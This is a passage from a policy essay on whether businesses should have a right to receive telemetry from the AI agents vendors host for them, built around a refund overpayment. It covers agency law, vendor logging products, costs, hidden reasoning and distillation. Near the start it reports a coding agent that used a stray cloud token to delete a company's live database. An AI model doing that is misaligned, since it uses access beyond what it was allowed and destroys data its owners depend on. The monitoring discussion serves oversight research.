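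The deployer often bears the loss without a court ruling. Brinsa describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. PocketOS had already lost its data before it could argue about who was responsible. The furniture retailer is in the same position because the €840 has already left its account. It needs the records to decide whether it has a claim against anyone else.

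### Supervising from the outside

In the CMA guidance's refund example, someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers and check that its decisions reflect the request and the amount due. If the agent gets refunds wrong, the business should quickly refine its prompts or workflows.

The retailer can do the checking with its own records, because its payment ledger and refund policy show that €840 was refunded against a limit of €200. Refining the workflow is harder, since the retailer has to know which step failed. It could ask the vendor to fix the problem without seeing the trace itself, but then it would have to accept the vendor's diagnosis and would still face the CMA if that diagnosis was wrong. The guidance advises businesses to discuss compliance with the company supplying the agent but doesn't mention logs, so the retailer gets only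 the logs it can persuade the vendor to share.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (the person who delegates) knows less than the agent (the person who does the work), both when choosing the agent and when judging the result. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this theory and the common law of agency to AI. Under that law, a human agent must make reasonable efforts to give the principal the facts the principal would want, and must keep accounts and present them to the principal. Kolt also asks whether a subagent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or to the human principal as well. This question applies closely to the refund, where the payments agent dealt only with the service agent and the retailer heard from neither.

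AI agents can produce detailed records automatically, so Kolt thinks they are in some ways easier to follow than human agents. Kolt is less hopeful about monitoring, because agents may work too fast and at too large a scale for people to keep up, and AI systems that monitor them can have the same faults. Monitoring also identifies problems without preventing them. A right to telemetry would therefore help most where somebody can act on the records.

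### Calls for visibility

Kolt wants more visibility into agents, through identifiers, surveillance, logging and wider access to the underlying models for external auditors. None of these recommendations would give the customer a right to telemetry. Two other works that supporters of such a right can draw on don't recommend one either.

Chan and colleagues, whose paper Kolt cites, assess three measures. The first is an agent identifier, a label on an agent's outputs that shows other parties that an agent produced them, or which agent did. It can carry a card listing the underlying model, the tools the agent may use and the companies behind it. The second is real-time monitoring, software that checks actions as they happen and can block them. The third is an activity log, which keeps inputs and outputs so that people can investigate harms later, even those that appear long after the agent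 has stopped running. Monitoring would have helped the retailer most. Chan and colleagues suggest flagging transactions above a certain amount and pausing them until the user approves.

Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of what people now do, records about agents become records about people, which governments or vendors could use for surveillance. Detailed logs also cost money to keep and take expertise to read. If banks and other services accepted only agents from certified vendors, customers might have to use those vendors even if the vendors logged excessively. Chan and colleagues would therefore give each party only the access it needs, and they suggest exploring voluntary standards for agents that users run themselves. They don't advocate introducing any of the three measures immediately. They also point out that people harmed by agents may lack the power to do anything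 about it, however much they can see.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) comes closer to the deployer's concerns. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The main report sets research priorities, and a companion report gives ten principles for managing agents. The third, auditability, is that an agent's decisions and actions must remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during a run and afterwards.

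The companion report recommends that agent developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters and results, and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. Developers should also build an interface where end users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should configure the logging to suit their operations, protect the logs and set up alerts. Whoever operates the orchestration layer should keep the audit trail coherent across agents. In the refund case, the vendor would have to link the records from both sides of the hand-off.

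However, the principle is only guidance on good practice, and "authorised parties" could mean the vendor's own auditors. A deployer can't configure logging in a hosted product that has no such setting. Supporters of a statute can fairly say that experts and some vendors' staff have already agreed on what a good record contains, but they still have to argue for the customer's right to receive it.

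### Inspection rights in agency law

Courts have long given principals a right to see their human agents' books. In *Manley v. Bonnel* (1882), the Superior Court of New York City held that this right rests on "different and stronger grounds" than a litigant's right to inspect an opponent's books, and that it exists without a court order. In *Yasuda Fire & Marine Insurance Co of Europe Ltd v Orion Marine* (1995), an underwriting agent refused to let its former principal inspect documents and computer databases. England's Queen's Bench Division held that the principal's inherent right of inspection outlasted the contract.

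The most useful precedent for telemetry is *Equitas v Horace Holman* (2007), in which a principal suspected its reinsurance broker of withholding money. Murrin and Ludlam, whose firm represented the principal, explain that such an agent must keep records that let the principal work out its position at any stage. The agent must also hand over copies of ledgers that record transactions made on the principal's behalf, even if those entries are mixed with other clients' data. The broker relied on a 1953 decision that lets professional advisers keep their working papers, but the judge declined to apply it to an agent's transaction records.

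If a court treated the vendor like the broker, the retailer would have a good claim to the tool call that paid out €840, and probably to the hand-off that ordered it. Its claim to the model's reasoning would probably be weaker, because that looks more like working papers. But the analogy itself may fail. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it owes the retailer nothing. The vendor is one, but it will normally describe itself as supplying a software service, without the special duties of a broker holding a client's money. Supporters can reply that the vendor's system spends the retailer's money in the retailer's name, whatever the contract calls the service, and that a statute could impose the broker's duty directly.

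### Why the vendor might refuse, and whether the deployer can insist

A vendor has an obvious reason to withhold the refund trace, because it shows that the €200 limit was lost inside the vendor's own software and would give the retailer the evidence for a claim. Kolt cites research suggesting that companies may deliberately exploit arrangements in which responsibility is divided among many parties. Vendors may also withhold logs without bad faith, to sell fuller ones as an extra or to protect trade secrets. A vendor confident in its product might share everything.

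Goryachev (2026) reports in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* that the legal and procurement teams of large companies now demand audit trails, an off switch and notice of model changes in every contract for an agent. This is weak evidence because it comes from a personal blog post. If it is right, access to telemetry depends partly on having a procurement team to bargain for it. The furniture retailer probably accepted the vendor's standard terms online.

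The EU's legislators thought that even banks needed help with technology contracts. In the preamble to DORA, the financial law that requires access clauses in some of these contracts, they wrote that financial companies often have difficulty negotiating suitable terms and can struggle to enforce audit rights they already have. A shop would presumably find both harder, but this is an inference from banks. A survey of what small deployers ask for and get would be far better evidence.

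### A specimen rule

"A right to telemetry" is vague until the details are specified. The following rule would meet most of the retailer's needs while letting the vendor keep some information secret.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which agents? | Agents that a vendor hosts for a business and that can move money, change the business's records, make commitments to outsiders or take decisions about individuals |
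| Which fields? | Tool calls with arguments, results, times and approvals; messages between agents; retrieved text as the model received it; messages to and from users; software versions. The vendor may withhold its standing instructions and hidden reasoning but must mark the gap |
| How fast? | Tool calls within one minute; the full trace within two working days of a request |
| What format? | A documented open format, with one trace identifier across all suppliers |
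| What price? | No charge for these fields; for anything more, the vendor's actual cost |
| How long? | The vendor keeps records for six months, even if the contract ends; the deployer may copy them |
| Who may monitor? | Any firm the deployer appoints, under a duty of confidentiality; the vendor may object only to a specific conflict of interest or security failing |
| What penalty? | No fee for any month in which the vendor refuses a valid request; in court, a presumption that the missing record would have supported the deployer; fines for repeated refusal |

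The right's scope depends on what an agent can do, so it includes the refund agent, which the AI Act's logging duties don't cover, but not an assistant that drafts emails for an employee to check. The choice of fields roughly follows the distinction between a broker's ledger and an adviser's working papers.

Several terms are meant to avoid mistakes that insurers' lawyers have already encountered. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, often have a contractual right to inspect an insurer's records. MMM Law's *Drafting Reinsurance Agreements* warns that many such clauses don't mention copying, so the insurer can refuse to allow it. The firm also advises stating that access continues after the contract ends and covers records held by third parties. If another company supplies the payments agent, the term on third-party records would require the vendor to obtain that company's records.

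The AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. A longer period would help with slow disputes, but it would leave customers' messages on the vendor's servers for longer, and the deployer can keep its own copy. The presumption resembles the one in the revised Product Liability Directive. The lost monthly fee is meant to give a small deployer a remedy that doesn't need a lawyer, since hardly anyone would go to court over €840.

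### The refund under this rule

By 14:03:18, one minute after the payment, the retailer's software would have an entry showing an €840 refund with no approval. It could alert a manager, who might switch off refunds while someone investigated. The alert would come too late to stop this payment, which went through three seconds after the payments agent was called. Stopping it would require a hard limit in the payment tool or the kind of hold on large transactions that Chan and colleagues describe. A right to records would not give the retailer either of these controls over the agent.

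Within two working days, the retailer would have the full trace, including the faulty hand-off where the limit disappeared. It could then search six months of records for other refunds that went wrong in the same way. The vendor could still withhold its standing instructions, so the retailer might not learn whether the limit disappeared because the service agent had been told to keep hand-offs short.

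The trace could also count against the retailer. If the retailer built the payment tool, the vendor can point out that the tool accepted €840 without checking for approval. The CMA also expects a business to act quickly once it realises that something is wrong. A retailer that received a live feed showing four hundred excessive refunds and did not read it would struggle to claim that it didn't know about them. Some small deployers may prefer not to have the feed unless they can also afford to have it monitored.

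### Records, indemnity or insurance

The argument is weakest where it infers a right to records from legal responsibility. The law often makes people pay for things they could not see. An employer is liable for a delivery driver's careless turn without having been in the van, and the CMA itself compares agents with employees. If the vendor promised to cover every loss its agent caused, the retailer could recover the €640 it overpaid without ever learning about the hand-off, and the vendor would not have to disclose any secrets. There is a good economic case for making the vendor pay, because it knows the agent's failure rate best and can do most to lower it.

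Supporters can answer that such promises are usually limited. Goryachev cites an insurance-industry report that says standard vendor contracts cap damages at twelve months of fees. If the retailer pays €500 a month, the cap is €6,000, which would cover nine overpayments of €640, but four hundred overpayments would cost €256,000. Insurance might cover some of the difference, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that insurers, courts and regulators are making businesses pay for chatbot errors.

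A deployer may also need proof to collect on an indemnity. Unless the vendor has agreed to pay regardless of fault, it can blame a badly written refund policy or the missing limit in the payment tool, and the trace may be the only way to settle the dispute. A contract that made the vendor pay for every error would remove this objection. The comparison with employees also helps vendors less than it seems to, because an employer can question the driver and read the driver's work email, while a hosted agent's deployer may have no similar way to investigate.

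A harder objection to indemnity is that money can't discharge some duties. The Hamm court ordered the clinic to stop making false claims, the CMA expects a business to correct a faulty agent, and the rejected forklift driver may be entitled to an explanation. A payment from the vendor would satisfy none of these duties. The objection is strong for agents that deal with consumers or make decisions about people, but much weaker for an agent that books a company's own travel, where the harm from a bad booking is mostly financial.

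Companies whose business is paying for losses want records too. According to IRMI's *The Reinsurer's Right to Information*, almost every reinsurance contract gives the reinsurer access to the insurer's books on the business it reinsures. CBP, an Australian law firm, warns that without such a right a reinsurer can be "left in the dark" about claims it has to pay. So taking out insurance may only move the demand for telemetry from the retailer to its insurer. But reinsurers generally get their access by contract, and CBP recommends express terms as the best way to secure it. Reinsurers are also large and expert, and insurers need their money, so they have much more bargaining power than a shop paying €500 a month.

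## The case for leaving access to contracts and open standards

A person can want deployers to see far more of what their agents do and still oppose a statute requiring it. The furniture retailer could refuse to buy an agent that comes without traces, and a vendor that wanted the sale would have to supply them. If agents changed, the vendor could change its records the same month, but the statute's list of fields would still be based on the agents that existed when it was written. A start-up with six customers also can't spread the cost of complying the way a vendor with thousands can, so a mandate might leave the retailer with fewer agents to choose from.

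There are signs of the competition this argument relies on. Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents, warns in *Agent Observability* that using agents without visibility into their decisions is a significant risk, and it calls records of the model's reasoning the most critical kind. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, more than fifty outside firms have built products on the interface that Anthropic's business customers use to retrieve their records. One of them, Global Relay, archives conversations for firms that must keep them under financial rules. Another, eSentire, monitors a customer's activity around the clock and responds to threats.

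Companies can also require telemetry from one another. Microsoft tells developers that reporting sessions, tool calls and errors is a "required component" of any agent that works with Agent 365, its system for managing a company's agents. This works like a mandate, but Microsoft can change it without new legislation.

### What three vendors export

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each document ways for a business to get records of what agents did. Anthropic's Cowork is an office-work agent that reads and edits files, browses the web and runs tasks for an employee. *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* and *Retrieve session transcripts* describe the two ways to get its records. OpenAI's *Tracing* covers agents that developers build on OpenAI's servers, and its *Compliance API documentation* covers company ChatGPT accounts, including the coding agent Codex. Enkrypt AI, a monitoring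 firm, adds that the ChatGPT logs include what connected apps return to the model. Microsoft describes the records from Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents.

| Route | Prompts and replies | Tool arguments and results | Retrieved content | Reasoning | Default | Plan | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Cowork, OpenTelemetry | If switched on | Arguments if switched on, shortened; results only as size and success | File paths, if switched on | Not listed | Off until an administrator sets a destination, then metadata only | Team, Enterprise | OpenTelemetry events, sent to the customer |
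| Anthropic Cowork, Compliance API | Yes | Yes, cut at 10,000 bytes unless the customer asks for more | Text of files; no web search results | Never | Off until the account's Primary Owner turns it on | Enterprise | JSON, for download |
| OpenAI agents, tracing | Yes | Yes, when available | As tool results | Not listed | On in the dashboard; export only if enabled for the organisation | API customers | OpenTelemetry JSON, for download |
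| OpenAI ChatGPT, compliance logs | Yes | Yes, for Codex and connected apps | Results from connected apps | Not listed | Customer needs a special key | Enterprise, Edu | Log files, for download within 30 days |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Yes, redacted | Yes, redacted and shortened | As tool results | Not listed | On with an Agent 365 licence or trial | Agent 365 | OpenTelemetry spans, shown in Microsoft's consoles |

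"Not listed" means the documentation describes no such field. "Metadata" here means facts about an event, such as its time, the tool's name and whether it succeeded, but not the text involved.

OpenAI's tracing would have served the retailer best. It records the call that creates a sub-agent and lists the sub-agent's model and tool calls beneath it, so the hand-off that dropped the €200 limit would probably appear in full. But OpenAI gives the trace to the account holder, which is the vendor if the retailer bought its agent from a company that built it on OpenAI's service. The same is true of a similar export for developers that Anthropic launched in beta on 14 October 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Both features give the vendor a better record to share, but the retailer still needs a contract that requires the vendor to share it.

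Copilot Studio would suit a retailer that built its own refund agent, because it provides records without any programming. However, Microsoft captures only sessions in which the user has signed in, so it would miss a complaint from a customer who hadn't. It also excludes agents that serve several organisations and agents with names longer than 42 characters.

Buyers can compare vendors on telemetry only if the documentation is accurate, and it isn't always. Datadog Security Labs created a Copilot Studio agent, changed its authentication settings, published it and shared it. Microsoft's documentation listed events for these actions, but after a day only two events had appeared, and neither recorded the authentication change. Datadog sells monitoring and benefits from finding such gaps, but the test is easy to repeat. Even so, a retailer choosing between two vendors is unlikely to run it.

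The open standard has also spread without making the records uniform. Cowork exports a tool's arguments in a field called `tool_input`, while Copilot Studio uses `gen_ai.tool.arguments`. Even among Anthropic's products, a customer may need several set-ups. Anthropic notes that the Cowork settings don't apply to its coding agent, and *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* describes a separate export for its Microsoft Office agents.

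### Claude Cowork in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Cowork launched on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for individual subscribers. Business customers soon got access too. Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, a guide last checked on 13 February, warned Enterprise customers that their audit tools did not capture Cowork sessions.

In an archived copy of its help page *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, dated 27 March, Anthropic said that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. Its advice to organisations that needed audit trails for compliance was "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads." Employees' conversation histories stayed on their own computers, and administrators could not export them. Owners could already receive OpenTelemetry data on usage, costs and tool activity, but Anthropic said this did not replace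 audit logging. Cowork was nevertheless on for business accounts unless an owner turned it off.

At least one other company tried to sell a remedy. In *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap*, a post dated 26 March 2026, MintMCP offered a gateway that would log the agent's calls to connected tools, but conceded that the gateway would not record Cowork's direct work on files and in the browser. MintMCP also called the gap "an architectural limitation, not a configuration issue", which suggested that buyers might wait a long time for Anthropic to fix it.

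Anthropic fixed most of it within five months. On 9 April it made Cowork generally available and, in *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, announced a fuller OpenTelemetry export, with new events covering tool calls, files read or changed, and whether a person had approved each action. Cowork reached the web and mobile in July. Transcripts of those sessions entered the Compliance API in beta on 3 August, and transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines followed on 11 August, both for Enterprise customers only. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says this "closes a gap". The transcripts left beta on 26 August.

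Several limits remain. In current versions of the desktop app, the OpenTelemetry export omits prompts, replies and tool inputs unless an administrator changes a setting on employees' devices. (Some older versions sent this content by default.) For sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app, the export contains only metadata, whatever the setting. The transcripts contain the text of both kinds of session but omit the model's reasoning. For sessions on employees' machines, they also omit Anthropic's standing instructions and the tool definitions. Because the transcripts record only what the agent asked for and what came back, they would not show a change to a file on the employee's computer that did not pass through the conversation.

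Supporters of contracts and standards can find a good deal of support in this history. Anthropic went from no transcripts to a finished product in less than eight months. Midway through that period, the EU postponed by sixteen months its logging duties for uses such as hiring. Anthropic also told customers plainly what was missing, so a bank could wait while a design studio went ahead. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, customers can now also run their own security software inside the isolated environment where Cowork works on an employee's machine. This feature is in beta, but it produces the kind of independent record that would be hard to specify in a statute.

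Supporters of a statute can point to the months before August, when an organisation whose agent deleted the wrong folder might have had only some tool events and whatever remained on one employee's computer. Anthropic warns in its training material for administrators that gaps left by late recording can't be filled in afterwards, and that it captures transcripts from employees' machines only while the Compliance API is on. A rule requiring records from the first day might have prevented the gap, but it might also have delayed the agent's release to businesses until August, and some of them would have minded the delay more than the gap.

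It is unclear why Anthropic acted. Pressure from large customers is a plausible explanation, and the August announcement mentions security and compliance teams that rely on the API. But Anthropic may have planned the feature from the start and launched the agent before the feature was ready. In that case the history reflects one company's engineering schedule, and a vendor less interested in large regulated customers might never have done the same.

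### Laws that list fields

The approval column in the refund trace shows how quickly a list of required fields can become outdated. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Monitoring* described a Cowork record that showed whether a tool call was accepted or rejected and whether that decision came from a setting, the customer's software or the user. Newer versions of the app also record the verdict of a classifier, an automatic check that can allow or block a call itself, and use separate values when the check fails. A statute drafted in the spring might have required the name of the person who approved each payment. By autumn, that field would have been empty for many calls, and the statute would not have required the classifier's verdict.

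Deadlines can also become outdated. The specimen rule above gives the vendor one minute to supply each tool call. OpenAI builds a trace only after the agent has finished a turn (one cycle of work), and the turn in its own example lasts 1 minute 37 seconds, so the early tool calls would arrive late. OpenAI also offers live events while the agent is working, and could probably use those to comply. A small vendor that had copied OpenAI's tracing design but not its live events would be breaking the law, even if its product were fairly good.

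Monitoring firms have trouble keeping up too. Fiddler warns customers that tracing for Anthropic's coding agent is in beta and may change between versions. LangChain cannot yet fully trace sub-agents in the agents that Anthropic hosts, because the sub-agents' activity arrives in a separate stream. A monitor with this limitation could miss the hand-off in the refund case. A legal right to the records would not fix this, because the monitoring firm would still have to write the software to trace the sub-agents.

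These examples count against a statute that names fields or formats in detail, but much less against one that requires the vendor to hand over, in a documented format, the tool calls, messages and approvals its own staff can see, and leaves the names to standards bodies. The specimen rule is closer to the second kind, since the word "approvals" would cover a classifier's verdict. But broad wording lets a vendor argue that almost any log complies, as Article 12 of the AI Act shows.

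Another drawback of the voluntary arrangement is that customers have to adapt when vendors change formats. OpenAI released a new system for conversation logs on 5 March 2026 and removed the old route on 5 June, so customers whose monitoring depended on the old route had three months to move. OpenAI lists only one partner, the legal-evidence firm Relativity, as supporting the new logs, although Elastic says its own product collects conversation messages. Anthropic removed file names from its activity records on 24 September, including from existing records. Customers can still look up a file's name by its identifier, and the change may well protect privacy, but no customer had to agree to it. A statute could require vendors to give notice before removing a field while still letting them change the format.

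### The cost of six months of records

Suppose a vendor's agent completes 10,000 runs a day, each run produces 40 spans, and each span is 8 kB. That is 3.2 GB a day, or about 586 GB over the six months for which the specimen rule requires records.

In recent years, the big cloud companies have charged about 2.5 US cents per gigabyte per month for plain storage and about 50 cents for each gigabyte a logging service takes in. At those prices, storing the full 586 GB would cost about $15 a month and taking in the new data about $49, for a total of roughly 0.02 cents per run.

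The assumed span size may be too small, because each model call repeats most of the earlier conversation and a complete trace stores the repeats. The turn in OpenAI's example has only 24 spans, but its model calls used 252,468 tokens. At about four characters per token, that is 1 MB of text, three times the 320 kB assumed for a run. Six months of such runs would fill about 1.8 TB and raise the monthly bill to about $200. If a monitoring service charged ten times as much to take in and search the data, the monthly bill would be about $1,600.

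Even the larger figure is small compared with the cost of running the agent. The lowest rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-priced model, is 10 cents per million tokens, which applies to repeated text. Even if all the input in OpenAI's example qualified for that rate and the output were free, 10,000 runs a day would cost about $250, or $7,600 a month. Basic records would add less than 3%. Both costs grow with the amount of text, so the ratio should be roughly the same for smaller agents.

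The cost of storage is therefore a weak objection to a mandate, and fixed costs are a better one. A vendor has to write the instrumentation, keep each customer's records separate, control who can read them, and answer requests within the deadline. A month of an engineer's time costs more than several years of the storage in the first calculation, and a start-up with six customers needs nearly the same software as a company with six thousand.

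Some start-ups could avoid much of this work by building on a platform that already does it. Microsoft says that agents built in Copilot Studio or Foundry, its developer platform, send their records automatically when the customer has an Agent 365 licence. OpenAI records traces by default. Relying on such platforms would make a mandate cheaper to obey, but it would push small vendors towards the largest platforms. Exempting small vendors would avoid that, but a start-up's agent can overpay a refund as easily as a large company's can.

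### Whether smaller customers can bargain

The argument from contracts depends on a deployer being able to get records by asking for them. A business with twelve employees does not negotiate with Anthropic. It can buy the Team plan, which Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* lists at $20 per person per month for 2 to 150 people, and Anthropic can change its prices and plans at its discretion. On that plan, the business can export OpenTelemetry data but cannot retrieve transcripts. If an employee starts a Cowork task on a phone, the account owner can learn that a tool ran but cannot get the text of the prompt or the tool's arguments.

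Since 12 February 2026, any organisation has been able to buy an Enterprise plan on Anthropic's website without speaking to a salesperson. A small business that buys one would get the same transcripts as a bank, including any improvements that banks had pressed for. This is the best answer to the worry about bargaining power, because a customer who can buy at a listed price may not need to bargain. But it works only where the vendor includes the records in a plan sold this way, at a price a small business can afford. OpenAI also reserves its compliance logs for Enterprise and Edu accounts, and refers organisations on other plans to its sales team. Microsoft charges for logging other companies' AI applications, which raises a related conflict of interest.

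A retailer that buys a refund agent from a smaller vendor may find no such list. It could look for another vendor, but changing agents means reconnecting the order and payment systems, rewriting the refund instructions and testing everything again. The retailer may also lose the old agent's records unless it has kept its own copies. OpenAI, for example, keeps compliance logs for only 30 days. Switching gets harder after the first purchase, so the retailer has most of its bargaining power before it buys, when it knows least about how the agent fails.

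This timing is a problem for the market argument even if vendors compete hard. Customers choose an agent by what it can do and what it costs, and many will not think about traces until something goes wrong. Some will be right not to care. Anthropic tells administrators that a record no one reviews "isn't actually a control", and accepts that a company that doesn't plan to review its records may leave the Compliance API off. Weak demand from small customers could mean that they have little use for telemetry, or that they have not yet had an incident like the €840 refund.

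A lighter rule could solve part of this problem. It might require vendors to state before the sale which actions they do not record, as Anthropic did on its help page. It might also require them to keep basic records by default, so that a customer can ask for them after an incident. Vendors could still choose their formats and charge for live monitoring. The retailer would know what it was buying, but it would still depend on the vendor to release the trace.

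## The case for limiting disclosure to protect secrets, security and privacy

A vendor that keeps full records can have good reasons to withhold some of them. The refund trace contains the vendor's standing instructions, how it splits work between two agents and perhaps the model's reasoning, and a competitor could learn from any of these. The trace also contains a customer's complaint and the name of any manager who approved the payment. People who favour limited disclosure would give deployers a narrower record, or let only auditors and regulators see the full one.

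Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, criticise vendors for charging for work that customers can't see, but take the reasons for hiding it seriously. Raw traces are long and full of false starts, so showing them would make a product harder to use. They also reveal how the vendor gets its models to reason, use tools and work together, so rivals could copy the design and attackers could look for weaknesses in it. Hiding the internal steps also lets the vendor change its models, prompts and tools without disturbing customers. Usability is a weak reason to refuse a deployer that has asked for the records, because the deployer can ignore whatever it doesn't need, but copying and attacks are more serious concerns.

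### Hidden reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and showed users only a summary of that reasoning. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI explained that it hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. It said monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so it could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, and it did not want users to see the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", and acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train models on o1's reasoning, and objected to the policy as a developer who builds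 on these models.

The monitoring argument partly supports giving outsiders access to a model's reasoning. If the reasoning can help catch a model that manipulates people, a shop whose customers talk to that model would want access too. But if thousands of deployers read the reasoning, their complaints about embarrassing passages would press the vendor to train those passages away, which might make the reasoning look better without improving the model's behavior. A few auditors with a duty of secrecy would put less pressure on the vendor.

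Vendors still withhold the raw text. Anthropic tells developers that they never see Claude's raw chain of thought. They can get a summary, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that their software passes back unchanged in longer tasks. On Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the summary is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. According to Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1*, the same default leaves blank the short notes that Claude Fable 5.1 writes between tool calls about what it has found and what it will do next. A company that builds a refund agent on Claude may therefore have an encrypted explanation of the missing €200 limit in its own logs that it cannot read.

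Some customers have been able to negotiate for a model's full reasoning. AWS, the Amazon business that resells Claude, justifies summaries in its *Extended thinking* as a way of "preventing misuse", but tells customers who need the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* offered the same access through its sales team "in rare cases". Anthropic evidently did not think every disclosure would destroy the reasoning's value.

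### How much a trace teaches an imitator

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Vendors worry that competitors will distil their models too. Several experiments show how much a student gains from training on the teacher's reasoning.

In mathematics, a student model learns a great deal more when it sees the teacher model's reasoning. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a teacher's solutions in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. Records of agents' runs contain much besides reasoning, so the comparison for agents is between students that see only the teacher's actions and students that also see its reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy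 (2026) used 2,322 successful runs in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro carried out tasks on websites. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) used 270 runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with hidden reasoning, carried out tasks in everyday apps.

| Experiment | Student's score without the reasoning | Student's score with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 10.4% (final answers only) | 44.2% (full reasoning) |
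| Lù and Reddy, websites | 33.6% | 41.5% (the teacher's written reasoning) |
| Kopiczko and colleagues, everyday apps | 44.4% (actions only) | 59.1% (summaries from OpenAI) |

Lù and Reddy's student model scored 31.0% before training, so training on the actions alone improved it very little. Kopiczko and colleagues' student started at 11.5%, and training on the actions alone produced about 70% of its total improvement. This second result is a problem for the specimen rule above, which lets the vendor withhold hidden reasoning but not tool calls. The two experiments used different students, tasks and training methods, so neither gives a reliable figure for a refund agent.

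Both students also scored below their teachers, one of which, Luna, scored 89.3%. A retailer's traces would show thousands of similar refunds. They would probably help someone build a rival refund agent, but would be much less useful for building a better general model. The risk is therefore greatest for small vendors whose whole product is one specialised agent.

A vendor that sells summaries of its model's reasoning may already have given up much of the protection it wanted from withholding the full text. Kopiczko and colleagues tested an open teacher model whose complete reasoning they could read. On average, student models trained on short summaries of that reasoning did at least as well as those trained on all of it.

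A vendor could also reword the reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) aims to keep the information in a trace while making it less useful for training. Its method targets passages that carry little content, such as the model's self-talk. Ma and colleagues consider removing self-talk to be limited protection. Their own rewriting method cut student models' accuracy by up to 61.3% while leaving the teacher's answers as good as before. But a reworded trace is no longer a record of what the model generated, and changes made to hinder imitators could also mislead someone investigating a refund.

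### The distillation disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and focused on coding, tool use and orchestration, the skills an agent needs most. That same month, OpenAI told a US House committee it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026).

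The US government then took up the complaint. A White House memo in April accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported. That week, a House committee advanced a bill to publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies and listed the models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

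Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said American companies also distil models, including Chinese ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Its report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also notes that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation through their terms of service.

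By Anthropic's account, the accused companies used the outputs that any customer receives, so none of them needed a legal right to telemetry. Such a right would tell rivals the most about hosted agents, because customers of those agents often get only the end result. A competitor could sign up as a customer, demand the traces and train on them. A statute could ban this and let vendors refuse direct competitors, but the companies in Anthropic's account were already breaking its terms, so a ban might not stop a determined competitor. Limiting the number of traces would also give limited protection, because Kopiczko and colleagues needed only 270 runs.

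Measures against distillation can also affect ordinary deployers. The three agencies suggested that AI companies subtly alter their outputs for suspected distillers without telling them. As The Next Web points out, a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to know. That customer would have good reason to want its agent's records.

### What trade secret law requires

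Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it and can't easily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, also from 2016, sets a similar test.

Standing instructions could pass this test if a vendor spent months refining them and restricted who could read them. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, made roughly this claim in February 2025, when it sued a rival for allegedly tricking the system into revealing its instructions. But Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its own Claude apps, so not every vendor regards them as valuable secrets. The claim is weaker still for the refund agent's basic design, because many engineers would guess that it searches a policy and passes payments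 to a separate agent. Both laws also generally let people work out a secret by studying a product they have lawfully obtained, unless they have agreed not to.

A secret stays protected when its owner shares it in confidence, as companies constantly do with suppliers and contractors. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data on pesticides, the US Supreme Court said that a company loses its property right in a secret when it discloses it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The specimen rule puts that duty on the monitor but not on the deployer, and vendors could reasonably insist that it cover both.

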